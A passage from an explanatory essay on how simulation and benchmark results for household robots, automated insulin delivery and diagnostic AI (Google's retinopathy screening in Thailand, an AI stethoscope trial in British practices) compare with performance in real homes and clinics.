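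Better simulation could catch the depth errors, but adding generic noise is not enough. Gervet and colleagues' end-to-end network did worse in the real world when they trained it with Habitat's model of depth noise, which suggests that the model did not match their camera. Similarly, Kadian and colleagues found that their simulator predicted real performance best with no random movement errors, although real robots never move exactly as commanded. Engineers would have to calibrate both kinds of error on the actual device, and for the depth errors they would also need simulated homes with mirrors and televisions that reflect as real ones do.

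### Household robots in 2026

Robots now do much more in unfamiliar homes than drive to a couch. In September 2026 Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model on household chores in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to a post by its chief executive, Adcock (2026). Park's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's announcement, gives the rules and the counts.

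The model first learned from Index, Figure's collection of recordings of human behavior. Engineers then trained a separate version for each of three chores with data from other places, so the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot. Figure compared these versions with others that had the same design and chore training but had not learned from Index.

| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
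|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | all four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying a living room | all 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | pillows and duvet corners at the head, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's text gives the total without Index as 9%, although its chart and counts show 8%.)

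Figure's trial of Helix 2.5 gave no partial credit and counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. If the robot's success with each toy was independent of the others, a 40% chance of putting away all 14 or so would mean that it succeeded with about 94% of individual toys. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that the scoring was blind. It also reports that Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of its predecessor, Helix 02, which had trained on data from the one place where Figure tested it. Figure gave neither an error rate nor the number of attempts for an earlier video in which Helix 02 emptied and refilled a dishwasher, as The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted, so the new trial is clearly better reported.

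The trial shows that training on Index first is much better than no earlier training, but not that it is better than other kinds of earlier training. The versions without Index started from random settings, whereas Helix 02 had started from an existing model trained on images and text. Figure chose the homes, supplied the objects and ran the trial, and it has a commercial interest in the result. In *Introducing Index*, the company describes the collection as the world's largest useful dataset for training robots.

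The 420 attempts also took place in only 30 homes, so they are not 420 independent tests. A success rate of 56% could mean that the robot works about half the time in every home, or that it always works in 17 homes and never in the other 13. The difference would matter to a buyer, but counts by chore don't show which is true.

A second company, Physical Intelligence, has reached a similar conclusion about training data. It makes π0.5, one of the models that Hickok tested on the small robot arm. When it trained a version without the data from robots in many other homes, the rate at which the model followed instructions fell from 86% to 66% in familiar settings and from 94% to 33% in unfamiliar ones. A robot seems to need experience of many homes to cope with a new one, though this too is a company's test of its own model.

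Evidence from outside the companies is harder to find. *Section 6 · what the recipe buys*, a personal web page about such models, mentions an evaluation by the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory in which a model never succeeded on unfamiliar glass surfaces or against backgrounds it had not seen. This account is second-hand and omits the number of attempts, so it deserves little weight. The experiment by Gervet and colleagues is more informative but not fully independent, because its authors include Chaplot, who had helped to develop the modular method, and Batra, who had helped to develop the end-to-end one.

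Their experiment had a fifth as many homes as Figure's and much simpler tasks, but the team published the outcome of every attempt and, for the two methods that use a floor plan, the cause of each failure. Researchers can do this for physical chores too. *CuriousBot* (2025) describes a mobile robot that opened drawers, lifted cloth and looked under objects, succeeding 82% of the time overall. The researchers sorted its failures into errors of perception, decision and movement, such as letting go too early.

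Engineers can use a breakdown like that to decide what to fix. Gervet and colleagues could conclude that better depth sensing might prevent five of the modular robot's six failures. Figure's counts show that Helix 2.5 failed 183 times, but not how often it dropped something, misjudged the room or ran out of time.

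## Automated insulin delivery, from virtual patients to people at home

Automated insulin pumps also work in people's homes, but their mistakes can make the user seriously ill within hours. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets glucose pass from the blood into the tissues, so they must inject it or pump it in. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which harms the body over years, while too much pushes it low, which is dangerous the same day. Trials usually report the share of time that a person's glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL).

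In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes. A control program, often on a phone, predicts where glucose is heading and calculates a dose, which a pump delivers under the skin. The cycle repeats day and night without anyone approving each dose, although users of most current systems still announce their meals. The program can withhold insulin but cannot remove what has already been delivered. Sensor readings also lag, and insulin acts slowly. Bequette, Cameron and colleagues (2016), in *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*, put the sensor's total delay at 10 to 20 minutes and the peak effect of fast-acting insulin at about 75 minutes.

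### Three hundred virtual patients

Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built a simulator, now called UVA/Padova, to test control programs before anyone wore them. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, describe its parts: virtual patients, a simulated sensor and a simulated pump. The patients are sets of equations that follow glucose minute by minute in the blood and in the slower-responding tissues:

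- change in blood glucose = production by the liver + absorption from food − use by the brain and red blood cells − loss in urine − flow into the tissues + flow back
- change in tissue glucose = flow from the blood − flow back − use by muscle and fat

Insulin acts mainly through the last term. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) gives it as (*V*₀ + *V*₁*X*) × *G*/(*K* + *G*), where *G* is the glucose in the tissues and *X* is the delayed effect of insulin. The tissues use glucose faster as *X* rises, and for a given *X* the rate levels off as *G* rises. *V*₀, *V*₁ and *K* differ from person to person, and a virtual patient is essentially a list of 26 such numbers.

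The team drew 300 lists of numbers at random, for 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The adults needed between 21 and 98 units of insulin a day, a range wide enough to expose a program that suited only average patients. Reliable data on how the numbers vary together existed only for adults without diabetes, so the team assumed the same variation in people with diabetes and shifted the averages.

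The simulated sensor had a delay, calibration errors and random errors that carried over from one reading to the next. Kovatchev and colleagues compared it with 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. About 69% of the real sensors' errors and 67% of the simulated sensor's errors were within 10 mg/dL, and larger errors were about equally common in both.

*Diabetes Technology*, a review of the field, reports that a simulated day takes less than two seconds to run. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a pump that jammed at full speed and began to empty its 300-unit reservoir into the patient. Glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes in a patient who was very sensitive to insulin, but took more than two hours to fall that far in an insensitive patient. Designers can use these times to decide how quickly an alarm must sound.

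### What the regulator accepted in 2008

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator on 18 January 2008 as a substitute for animal trials, according to Cobelli (2022), in *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*. On 17 April it allowed the Virginia team to begin a trial in people on simulated evidence alone. The acceptance had narrow limits:

- It covered tests of control programs that come before human trials. Kovatchev and colleagues call simulation a prerequisite for clinical trials and not a substitute.
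- It covered a single meal. Dalla Man and colleagues say that this applied to both the 2008 and 2013 versions, and that simulations of several meals "would not be realistic" because the virtual patients' bodies do not change during the day.
- It did not make the simulator an approved product. Kovatchev and colleagues wrote that it was premature to claim an FDA approval label.
- It did not clear any particular control program. Developers in a research consortium sent their programs to the Jaeb Center, which held a full copy of the simulator and ran the virtual trials. They submitted 140 versions from about 16 projects before going to the FDA.

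In their 2009 paper, the simulator's makers compared two control programs over three identical days with three meals each. That is a reasonable way to compare programs, but a real person's days are never identical.

### From the hospital to the hotel

The first trials took place in hospitals. The University of Virginia reported in 2009 that researchers had tested the system on 20 patients, 11 of them in Virginia, six in Padova and three in Montpellier. *Closed-loop artificial pancreas using subcutaneous glucose sensing and insulin delivery* (Clarke, Anderson and colleagues, 2009) reports that in the Virginia trial the system controlled glucose after breakfast as well as the patients did themselves, and was significantly better at preventing low glucose overnight.

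Hospital trials missed many everyday problems. Del Favero, Magni and colleagues (2014), in *From In- to Out-patient Artificial Pancreas Studies*, describe later hospital trials in which a physician and an engineer were always present and staff took blood at least every half hour. The control program ran on a computer wired to the other parts, which kept patients from moving freely. In a hospital trial by Bequette and colleagues, ten people ate five meals without telling the program. These patients also mostly sat or lay still, with hourly blood tests and a bed in the middle of the room.

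In 2012 the Virginia and Padova teams and their partners moved their trials to hotels and a guest house, with a phone as the controller. *Feasibility of Outpatient Fully Integrated Closed-Loop Control* (Kovatchev, Renard and colleagues, 2013) reports on 20 adults who each stayed 42 hours, with insulin under automatic control for about the last 28. Staff in nearby rooms watched the data remotely and listened for alarms at night through a baby monitor. All the links between the system's parts worked 97.7% of the time, well above the trial's target of 80%. The remaining 2.3% amounts to about 33 minutes a day, and the pump delivered no insulin while its own link was down.

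Two of the 20 participants developed high glucose and ketones, acids that build up when the body lacks insulin, because the pump or its insertion site had failed. Both failures happened before automatic control began, so the control program did not cause them. The researchers rescheduled both participants and analysed only their second stays. This was fair in a trial of whether a phone could run the system, but the results omit a failure that home users would face.

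The simulator's makers had tested a pump stuck at full speed, whereas the hotel patients were not getting their insulin. That failure is easy to simulate by setting the dose to zero, but a simulator cannot show how often it happens or how often the pump detects it. Bequette and colleagues say that many tubing failures do not trigger the pump's pressure alarm, and that the usual precaution is to replace the tubing every three days.

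Connections between devices also needed physical testing. Del Favero and colleagues found that a wired joint between two devices was the weak point of the hotel system, and that its wireless links were not reliable enough for long-term use at home. They switched to other pumps. When they then compared control programs, they excluded periods when faulty hardware had affected glucose, so the comparison shows how the programs perform on working equipment.

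### Meals, exercise and a diabetes camp

Patients in hotels could also eat and exercise more normally. Bequette and colleagues studied 15 people in hotels without asking them to announce meals. A large meal can require 15 units of insulin at once, compared with a background rate of about one unit an hour, and a program that has to detect the meal from rising glucose responds late. Their program looked for such rises and also used typical eating patterns to anticipate meals.

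One participant reacted differently to the same exercise on consecutive days. On the first day, glucose rose quickly after lunch and the program gave too much insulin. The participant then exercised at 3 p.m., glucose fell too low, and staff had to give extra carbohydrate. The next day the participant exercised at the same time with a similar amount of insulin still active, and glucose hardly changed. A virtual patient with 26 fixed numbers would have reacted the same way on both days. Bequette and colleagues found the simulator useful for regulatory purposes but not for fine-tuning their program. This was because the FDA had accepted the simulator only for whole populations, and they wanted to study the extreme patients for whom the program failed.

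*Coming of age*, a 2016 review, lists randomized trials in camps and hotels. "Ordinary pump" here means that patients could see the sensor readings but chose their own doses.

| Setting | Participants | Length | Measure | Automated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes camp | 56 children and adolescents | 1 night | episodes of low glucose | 7 | 22 (ordinary pump) |
| Diabetes camp | 20 children and adolescents | 5–6 nights | time between 70 and 150 mg/dL | 62% | 55% (ordinary pump) |
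| Diabetes camp | 21 adolescents and adults | 6 days and nights | time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 69.9% | 73.1% (pump that stops when glucose is low) |
| Restaurant and hotel | 18 adults | 40 hours | index of low-glucose risk | 0.64 | 1.12 (ordinary pump) |

The two differences in time within the range could easily be due to chance. The clearest benefit in these early trials was fewer lows, which fits the first hospital results.

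In a later home trial, 17 adults used an automated system for one day in a clinic and seven days at home, and an ordinary pump for an equal period (Leelarathna, Dellweg and colleagues, *Day and night home closed loop insulin delivery in adults*). Another home trial, which Kovatchev, Cheng and colleagues began in summer 2014, ran around the clock for six months (*Feasibility of Long-Term Closed-Loop Control*). Kovatchev's *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* reports that glucose control improved and episodes of low glucose became rarer.

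The first commercial system, Medtronic's 670G, entered use in 2017 after a trial without a comparison group. *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* (2018) counted 27 randomized trials conducted outside hospitals by June 2018 and found that automated delivery increased time in the target glucose range. The FDA later approved Control-IQ, a pump that runs a program developed in Virginia, after a multi-centre trial found it more effective than existing treatments (MLO, *FDA approves UVA-developed artificial pancreas*). The failures described here therefore occurred in devices that help most of their users.

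### How a false low becomes a real high

Lying on the sensor for ten minutes or more can make its reading fall steeply while blood glucose stays the same. The reading rises again when the pressure ends. Users call this a compression low, and it happens mostly during sleep.

Here is how one could unfold for a child weighing 30 kg, the average for the virtual children in the 2013 simulator. The child uses about 16.5 units of insulin a day. If half of that is background insulin, the background rate is 0.34 units an hour. A clinical rule of thumb, which Dalla Man and colleagues also used for their virtual patients, divides 1,700 by the daily insulin to estimate how far one unit lowers glucose, giving 103 mg/dL for this child. The times and readings below are invented, but the cut-off of 77 mg/dL comes from the safety rules in *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night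 automated closed-loop insulin delivery*, the plan for a home trial in children and adolescents.

1. At 2:00 the child's glucose is steady at 105, and the child rolls onto the sensor.
2. At 2:15 the sensor reads 70. The program stops the insulin, although the blood is still at 105.
3. At first nothing happens to the child's glucose, because insulin from earlier in the night is still working.
4. At 3:00 the child rolls off, the reading recovers and the insulin starts again. The child has missed 45 minutes of it, or 0.26 units.
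5. Over the next few hours glucose rises by about 0.26 × 103, or 27 mg/dL, to 132.

A rise to 132 mg/dL is harmless, but a parent who believes the alarm may also give the child juice. Staff in the hotel trial gave adults about 15 grams of carbohydrate for a low. With the average virtual child's ratio of 23.6 grams per unit of insulin, that amount would add 65 mg/dL and take the child to about 197, above the target range. Bequette and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which a program mistakes the steep recovery of the reading for a meal and delivers too much insulin, causing a real low.

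Adding random noise to a simulated sensor does not produce this sequence. Suppose each reading has an independent error that averages zero and is typically about 10 mg/dL, roughly as in the comparison with the 56 real sensors. A child at 105 mg/dL would then get a reading of 77 or lower about once in 400 readings, or once every four nights. Each such reading stops the insulin for five minutes, which raises glucose by about 3 mg/dL. The false low above needs nine of these readings in a row, which independent noise would produce about once in 10²³ tries.

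A glucose sensor with an average error close to zero can still cause insulin delivery to stop for 45 minutes. For example, over an eight-hour night it could read 40 mg/dL too low for nine readings and 4 mg/dL too high for the other 87.

Kovatchev and colleagues knew that independent noise was unrealistic, so errors in their simulator carried over from one reading to the next. This makes runs of low readings more likely, but it does not link them to sleep or reproduce their steep fall and recovery. Their check against real sensors could not have revealed these omissions, because it counted how often errors of each size occurred, and those counts do not depend on the order of the readings.

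### People who stop trusting the alarm

How much this matters at home depends on the people there. Altnickel (2026), in *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, followed a 10-year-old using a current automated system for 14 days. Glucose control improved overall, but carers had to intervene on 12 of the 14 nights, for one to two hours each time. Pressure on the sensor repeatedly led the system to cut insulin, and glucose then rebounded. The carers gave 18 manual corrections and made more than 85 other entries.

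This is one selected child, and Altnickel does not say how many of the 12 highs above 250 mg/dL followed a false low. By the rule of thumb, if background insulin is half of a person's daily dose, missing an hour of it raises glucose by about 1,700/48, or 35 mg/dL, whatever the size of the dose. Glucose would take about nine hours without background insulin to rise from 105 to the child's highest reading of 419, so food or some other fault probably contributed.

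The carers also became less responsive to the alarms, which often came in clusters at night. Altnickel does not report that they switched the automation off. But a family that switches it off after too many false alarms loses its benefit, and one that ignores the alarms may miss a real episode of low blood sugar. Simulations whose patients wear the device without interruption include neither problem.

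Such failures can also disappear from trial results. Suppose glucose stays in range 75% of the time with automation on and 60% with it off. Someone who turns it off for a third of the time will average 70%, but a report that counts only the automated hours will show 75%. Bequette and colleagues list time spent under automatic control among the things to consider in a trial, and reporting it would let readers see the difference.

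Simulated people can behave in different ways if someone programs them to. According to Cobelli, researchers combined 200 virtual bodies with 100 patterns of behavior, including alert settings and how often people did fingerstick tests, for a 2016 FDA decision on whether patients could dose insulin from a Dexcom sensor without a fingerstick test. They added 20,000 more combinations for people who do not feel their glucose falling. As with Waymo's remote workers, the hard part is finding out how real people behave after a week of false alarms.

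### What the simulator got right, and what its makers added

The simulator did reproduce some failures. In the 2009 comparison, one type of control program gave too much insulin after meals and caused low blood sugar a few hours later, as researchers had already seen in patients. Del Favero and colleagues found that a newer program, which had beaten its predecessor in simulation, also appeared to do better at dinner in people, although they compared a group of six patients with a separate group of twelve.

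Simulation also cut development from several years to six months, according to UVA Health's *Artificial pancreas could revolutionize treatment of type 1 diabetes*. *Recent Advances in Computer Simulation for Diabetes Treatment and Care* (Colmegna, Toffanin and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports a reduction from years to months. These estimates come from the simulator's home university and from researchers who work with such simulators, but skipping animal trials plausibly saves that much. The saving applies only to the time before the first human test, and the trials in people took years more.

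Researchers have since added many of the missing causes:

- *Sensor faults.* Del Favero, Sparacino and Cobelli (2012), in *Models for In Silico Simulation of Possible Failures*, used 24 recordings of about eight hours each to model lost links, invalid readings and pressure on the sensor. They represent pressure as a switch that turns on and off, smoothed so that the reading falls and recovers gradually.
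- *Low glucose.* The 2008 version underestimated lows, according to Resalat and colleagues (2019), in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. Insulin becomes more effective as glucose falls below a threshold, and the 2013 version strengthens the insulin term accordingly. Dalla Man and colleagues checked this on 32 people whose glucose they had lowered to 50 mg/dL in a clinic.
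- *Time of day.* In the earlier versions, the same meal gave the same result at breakfast and dinner, as the 2026 review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, extended the simulator from a single meal to a single day.
- *Exercise.* Resalat and colleagues built a separate set of virtual patients who exercise, using data from 20 real people. The UVA/Padova simulator does not model exercise, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*.

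A better simulator could therefore have caught most of these failures, but building it required measurements from people. Once developers have a model of a fault, they can test remedies cheaply in simulation. *Detection of compression artifacts in time-series data from continuous glucose monitoring sensors* (Idi, Prendin and colleagues, 2023) reports detecting 75% to 83% of simulated compression lows. *Unsupervised Retrospective Detection of Pressure Induced Failures in Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* (Idi, Facchinetti and colleagues, 2024) reports detecting 55% in real recordings. Because the two methods differ, the difference between their results does not measure a sim-to-real gap. Another detector caught a higher share, 88% of the events in 1,125 nights of home use, according to Bequette and colleagues.

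### Controllers that learn from virtual patients

Developers now use the virtual patients to train controllers as well as test them. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) combines a controller that learns by trial and error with a conventional one that plans ahead, and adds a limiter to prevent unsafe doses. The researchers tested it on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children in an open-source copy of the UVA/Padova simulator, but not on real patients. They describe the simulator as approved by the FDA and the test conditions as highly consistent with clinical practice. Both descriptions go further than the FDA's 2008 acceptance of the simulator.

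A controller trained on virtual patients could learn doses that are safe only for them, much as robots in Habitat could benefit from sliding along walls. If the simulated body recovers too easily from low glucose, as in the 2008 version, trial and error will favor more insulin than a real person can tolerate. A limiter may prevent the worst doses, but if it relies on the same sensor as the controller, it will also stop insulin when that sensor falsely reads low.

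Developers could check for some of this before a hospital trial by adding the published sensor faults to their simulations, leaving meals unannounced and running the finished controller in a second simulator. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* (2011) describes one candidate, a Cambridge University simulator whose virtual patients differ from one another and also change over time. The simulator can also simulate lost links and wrong carbohydrate estimates.

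## Diagnostic AI in working clinics

An insulin pump acts on its own calculations, but diagnostic AI affects a patient only when someone acts on its answer. Developers usually test these systems on stored images or recordings instead of in a physics simulator. These benchmarks use data from real patients but don't test how the systems are used in a clinic.

### What a benchmark score measures

In a diagnostic benchmark, the correct answer for each image or recording usually comes from a panel of specialists or a more thorough test. Developers run the system on every item and report its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

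For example, researchers in London tested an AI stethoscope that listens for signs of heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly. It had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 80%, according to Imperial College London's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics*. If doctors used it on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had heart failure, those rates would give these results:

| | Has heart failure | Does not have it |
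|---|---|---|
| **Device flags the patient** | 91 | 180 |
| **Device clears the patient** | 9 | 720 |

The device flags 271 of the 1,000 patients, and two-thirds of those flagged do not have heart failure. If only 10 of the 1,000 had it, about 96% of the flags would be wrong at the same sensitivity and specificity. A doctor therefore can't judge from a benchmark score how reliable a flag is without knowing how common the disease is among the patients examined.

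Relying on the score also means assuming that the clinic can produce input as clear as the benchmark's, that doctors and nurses will keep using the system, and that patients can get the follow-up care it recommends. Studies often fail to check even the first assumption. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites a review in which about 31 studies of AI eye screening left out images that the system could not grade.

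### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. A photograph of the back of the eye can reveal this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in time for treatment. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026), Google researchers reported in 2016 that a system trained on more than 128,000 images detected the condition with a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity above 93% on two separate test sets. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues tested the system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of which were good enough to grade.

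Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, or one for every 22,500 patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, whose answer could take ten weeks. Google's system was meant to give a result in under ten minutes.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the system refused to grade more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the developers had programmed the system to reject images below a certain quality to keep its answers accurate. Clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on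 another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses also lost time retaking or editing rejected photographs, and were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in the rejected images.

When a system refuses to grade some images, many more people without the disease can be referred. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and the system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on the images it grades. If it grades everyone, it refers 135 people, 45 of whom don't have the disease. If it refuses to grade the images of a fifth of the patients and the clinic refers them all, 308 people have to travel, 216 of whom don't have the disease. On a benchmark made up only of gradable images, the system scores the same 90% and 95% in both cases.

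The share of patients affected may have been higher than the share of images, because a clinic may photograph both eyes. If the system rejects each image with a 20% chance, independently of the other, 36% of patients will have at least one image rejected. Bad lighting in a room would probably affect both images, so the true share would lie between 20% and 36%.

Slow internet connections also delayed screening because the system sent each image to Google's computers for grading. One nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day. Patients had been waiting since 6 a.m.

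The system helped in some places. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own was "unstoppable" with it.

Google had access to images from the Thai programme and could have estimated how many patients the system would turn away by keeping the ungradable images in its test set. Timing a few uploads from each clinic would have revealed the slow connections. But no set of images could show whether a patient can afford a day's travel to a specialist.

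### The later trial and what followed

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*) tested a deep-learning screening system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. Retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard, and the team compared the system's and the specialists' results with those of a separate panel.

| For retinopathy that threatens sight | Sensitivity | Specificity |
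|---|---|---|
| Google's system | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Specialists checking the images | 84.8% | 95.5% |

The system missed about 9 in 100 patients with sight-threatening disease and the specialists missed about 15, a difference that chance would rarely produce. This is much stronger evidence than the earlier benchmarks because it comes from new patients in working clinics. But the trial ran from December 2018 to March 2020, so it did not test the changes that Google was still working out with Thai medical staff in April 2020. It also excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed. The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), a total that includes referrals for disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images.

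The trial had no comparison group screened the old way, so it could not show whether the system saved anyone's sight. Yuan and Lee, in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), a comment published with the trial, note that benefits such as patients being more likely to attend a referral were "implied but unproven", and that specialist care may be unavailable even when the screening works.

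Later trials elsewhere measured attendance. In Rwanda, researchers randomly gave 275 patients who needed a referral either an immediate result from an AI system or a later one from a human grader. Attendance was 51.5% with the immediate result and 39.6% with the later one, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) describes a trial among young people with diabetes. Everyone offered AI screening during a diabetes appointment completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye clinic in the usual way.

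A rough calculation combines the Thai and Rwandan figures. With the Thai specialists' sensitivity and the lower Rwandan attendance, 34% of people with the disease would be both identified and seen by a specialist (0.848 × 0.396). Changing only the sensitivity, to that of the AI system, raises this to 36%, while changing only the attendance, to the higher Rwandan rate, raises it to 44%. The two countries differ, so these percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest that a fast answer may help patients more than a more accurate one. Even with the faster answer, about half of the referred patients in Rwanda did not attend.

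Google has since licensed the system to partners in India and Thailand, who aim to provide six million screenings, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand*. In *Google ร่วมมือ Perceptra ให้บริการตรวจคัดกรองภาวะเบาหวานขึ้นจอประสาทตาด้วย AI แก่ผู้ด้อยโอกาส 1 ล้านคน*, Google's country director for Thailand, หวาง (2025), announced that Thailand would receive about one million of these over ten years, or about 100,000 a year in a country where six million people have diabetes. In November 2026, the Thai health ministry and the drug company Bayer announced a plan to use AI to screen the retinas of four million people, according to the Thai news site Sanook.

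Google's system has screened more than 600,000 patients in India for diabetic retinopathy. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, rechecked a random sample of 4,537 of them and found a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease. The system graded every severe case it missed as moderate, so these patients' results still showed disease. Most of the researchers worked for Google, but checking a random sample after release is a good way to monitor a system, and other developers could do the same.

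Other companies' systems may do much worse. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) compared several for use in Indian public clinics. Their sensitivity ranged from 60% to 98% and their specificity from 14% to 96%.

### An AI stethoscope in British general practices

The AI stethoscope in the earlier example records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms then give yes-or-no answers about a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke) and diseased heart valves. In an earlier London study, *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, researchers obtained usable recordings from at least 93% of patients, so the device avoided the Thai system's input problem. They suggested that doctors might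 keep using it, unlike some other devices, because it upgraded a familiar tool.

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, tested AI-enabled stethoscopes in 205 British general practices. They randomly assigned 96 practices, with about 702,000 patients, to receive the stethoscopes and training. The other 109, with about 851,000 patients, carried on as usual. Under the trial's published protocol, doctors decided when to use the device. After 12 months the researchers counted new diagnoses of heart failure in health service records.

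Practices with the stethoscopes diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The trial detected no increase, and an increase of more than about 2% is unlikely. The algorithm detects only a weakly pumping heart, but the researchers counted every type of heart failure, so it could not have helped with some of the diagnoses.

Doctors also used the device very little. The 972 who tried it made 12,725 recordings, or about 13 each over the year, from at most 1.8% of the practices' patients. After 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). Kelshiker told Digital Health that the device added steps to routine care and did not connect well with patients' electronic records. Tests on stored heart sounds could not have predicted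 the low use, but a pilot in a few practices might have, if it had lasted long enough for the novelty to wear off.

### Patients examined with the device

The researchers also compared patients examined with the stethoscope to similar patients from the other practices. The examined patients were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure, 3.45 times as likely with atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as likely with valve disease. News reports from August 2025, before the full paper appeared, presented these results as a success.

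Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) why the comparison between examined patients and other patients is weak evidence. The trial assigned practices at random, but doctors chose which patients to examine. The researchers could link only about half of the examined patients to their records. The comparison patients had seen a doctor or nurse in person at least once, but not necessarily for a heart examination.

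Doctors' choices about whom to examine could alone produce a gap like this. Suppose doctors use the device on 1,000 people, 200 of whom are short of breath. If 10% of the breathless patients and 1% of the others have detectable heart failure, the doctors will diagnose 28 cases. Among 1,000 comparison patients of the same ages, perhaps only 50 are short of breath, which gives about 14 or 15 cases. The examined group has almost twice the rate even if the device contributes nothing. Researchers can match patients on age and recorded illnesses, but coded records omit many symptoms.

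The trial's totals also suggest that the device did not cause the whole increase. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports 1,342 new cases of heart failure in the practices with stethoscopes. If the true effect were a 2% increase, the top of the confidence interval, the device would have added about 26 of them. If it had also multiplied the examined patients' rate by 2.33, those 26 would be 57% of the cases among examined patients, leaving only about 20 that doctors would have found anyway. Twenty cases in 12,725 examinations is 1.6 per 1,000, lower than the 1.9 per 1,000 for all registered patients, most of whom had no reason to have their hearts checked. The estimate is rough, partly because some patients had less than a full year of records after their examination. But doctors are unlikely to have chosen patients with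 below-average risk, so much of the 2.33-fold difference probably reflects whom they chose.

The 70% figure shows how badly the stethoscope fitted into the working day, much as switching off insulin automation shows how users feel about alarms. It does not measure the device's effect on diagnosis. Medcalf's article, published by Imperial College London, says the overall result was flat mainly because many doctors did not use the device consistently. That is plausible, but the result would also have been flat if the device added little even when doctors used it. The practices that kept using it may also have had keener doctors or sicker patients, so their results cannot show what would have happened if every practice had continued.

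To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign individual patients with the same symptoms to an examination with an AI stethoscope or an ordinary one, then give everyone a heart scan. That would measure what the device adds to a doctor's judgment. TRICORDER tested whether giving the devices to practices leads to more diagnoses, which matters more to a health service deciding whether to buy them. Giving them out the way the trial did had no such effect.

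Digital Health also reports that two-thirds of the people whom the device flagged for suspected heart failure did not have it. This is the share to expect from the London accuracy figures if about one in ten of the patients examined has the disease, as in the table above, so it need not be a failure that the earlier tests missed. Florian Klinglmueller, a StatsChat reader, noted a more worrying figure in the full paper, a sensitivity of only 20% to 40%, but could not find how the researchers had established which patients had heart failure. Until that is clear, the figure can't be compared with the earlier 91%.

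### Recalls of authorised devices

The FDA clears most AI medical devices through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The route does not require a trial in people. Two studies have examined whether devices with less clinical testing have more recalls.

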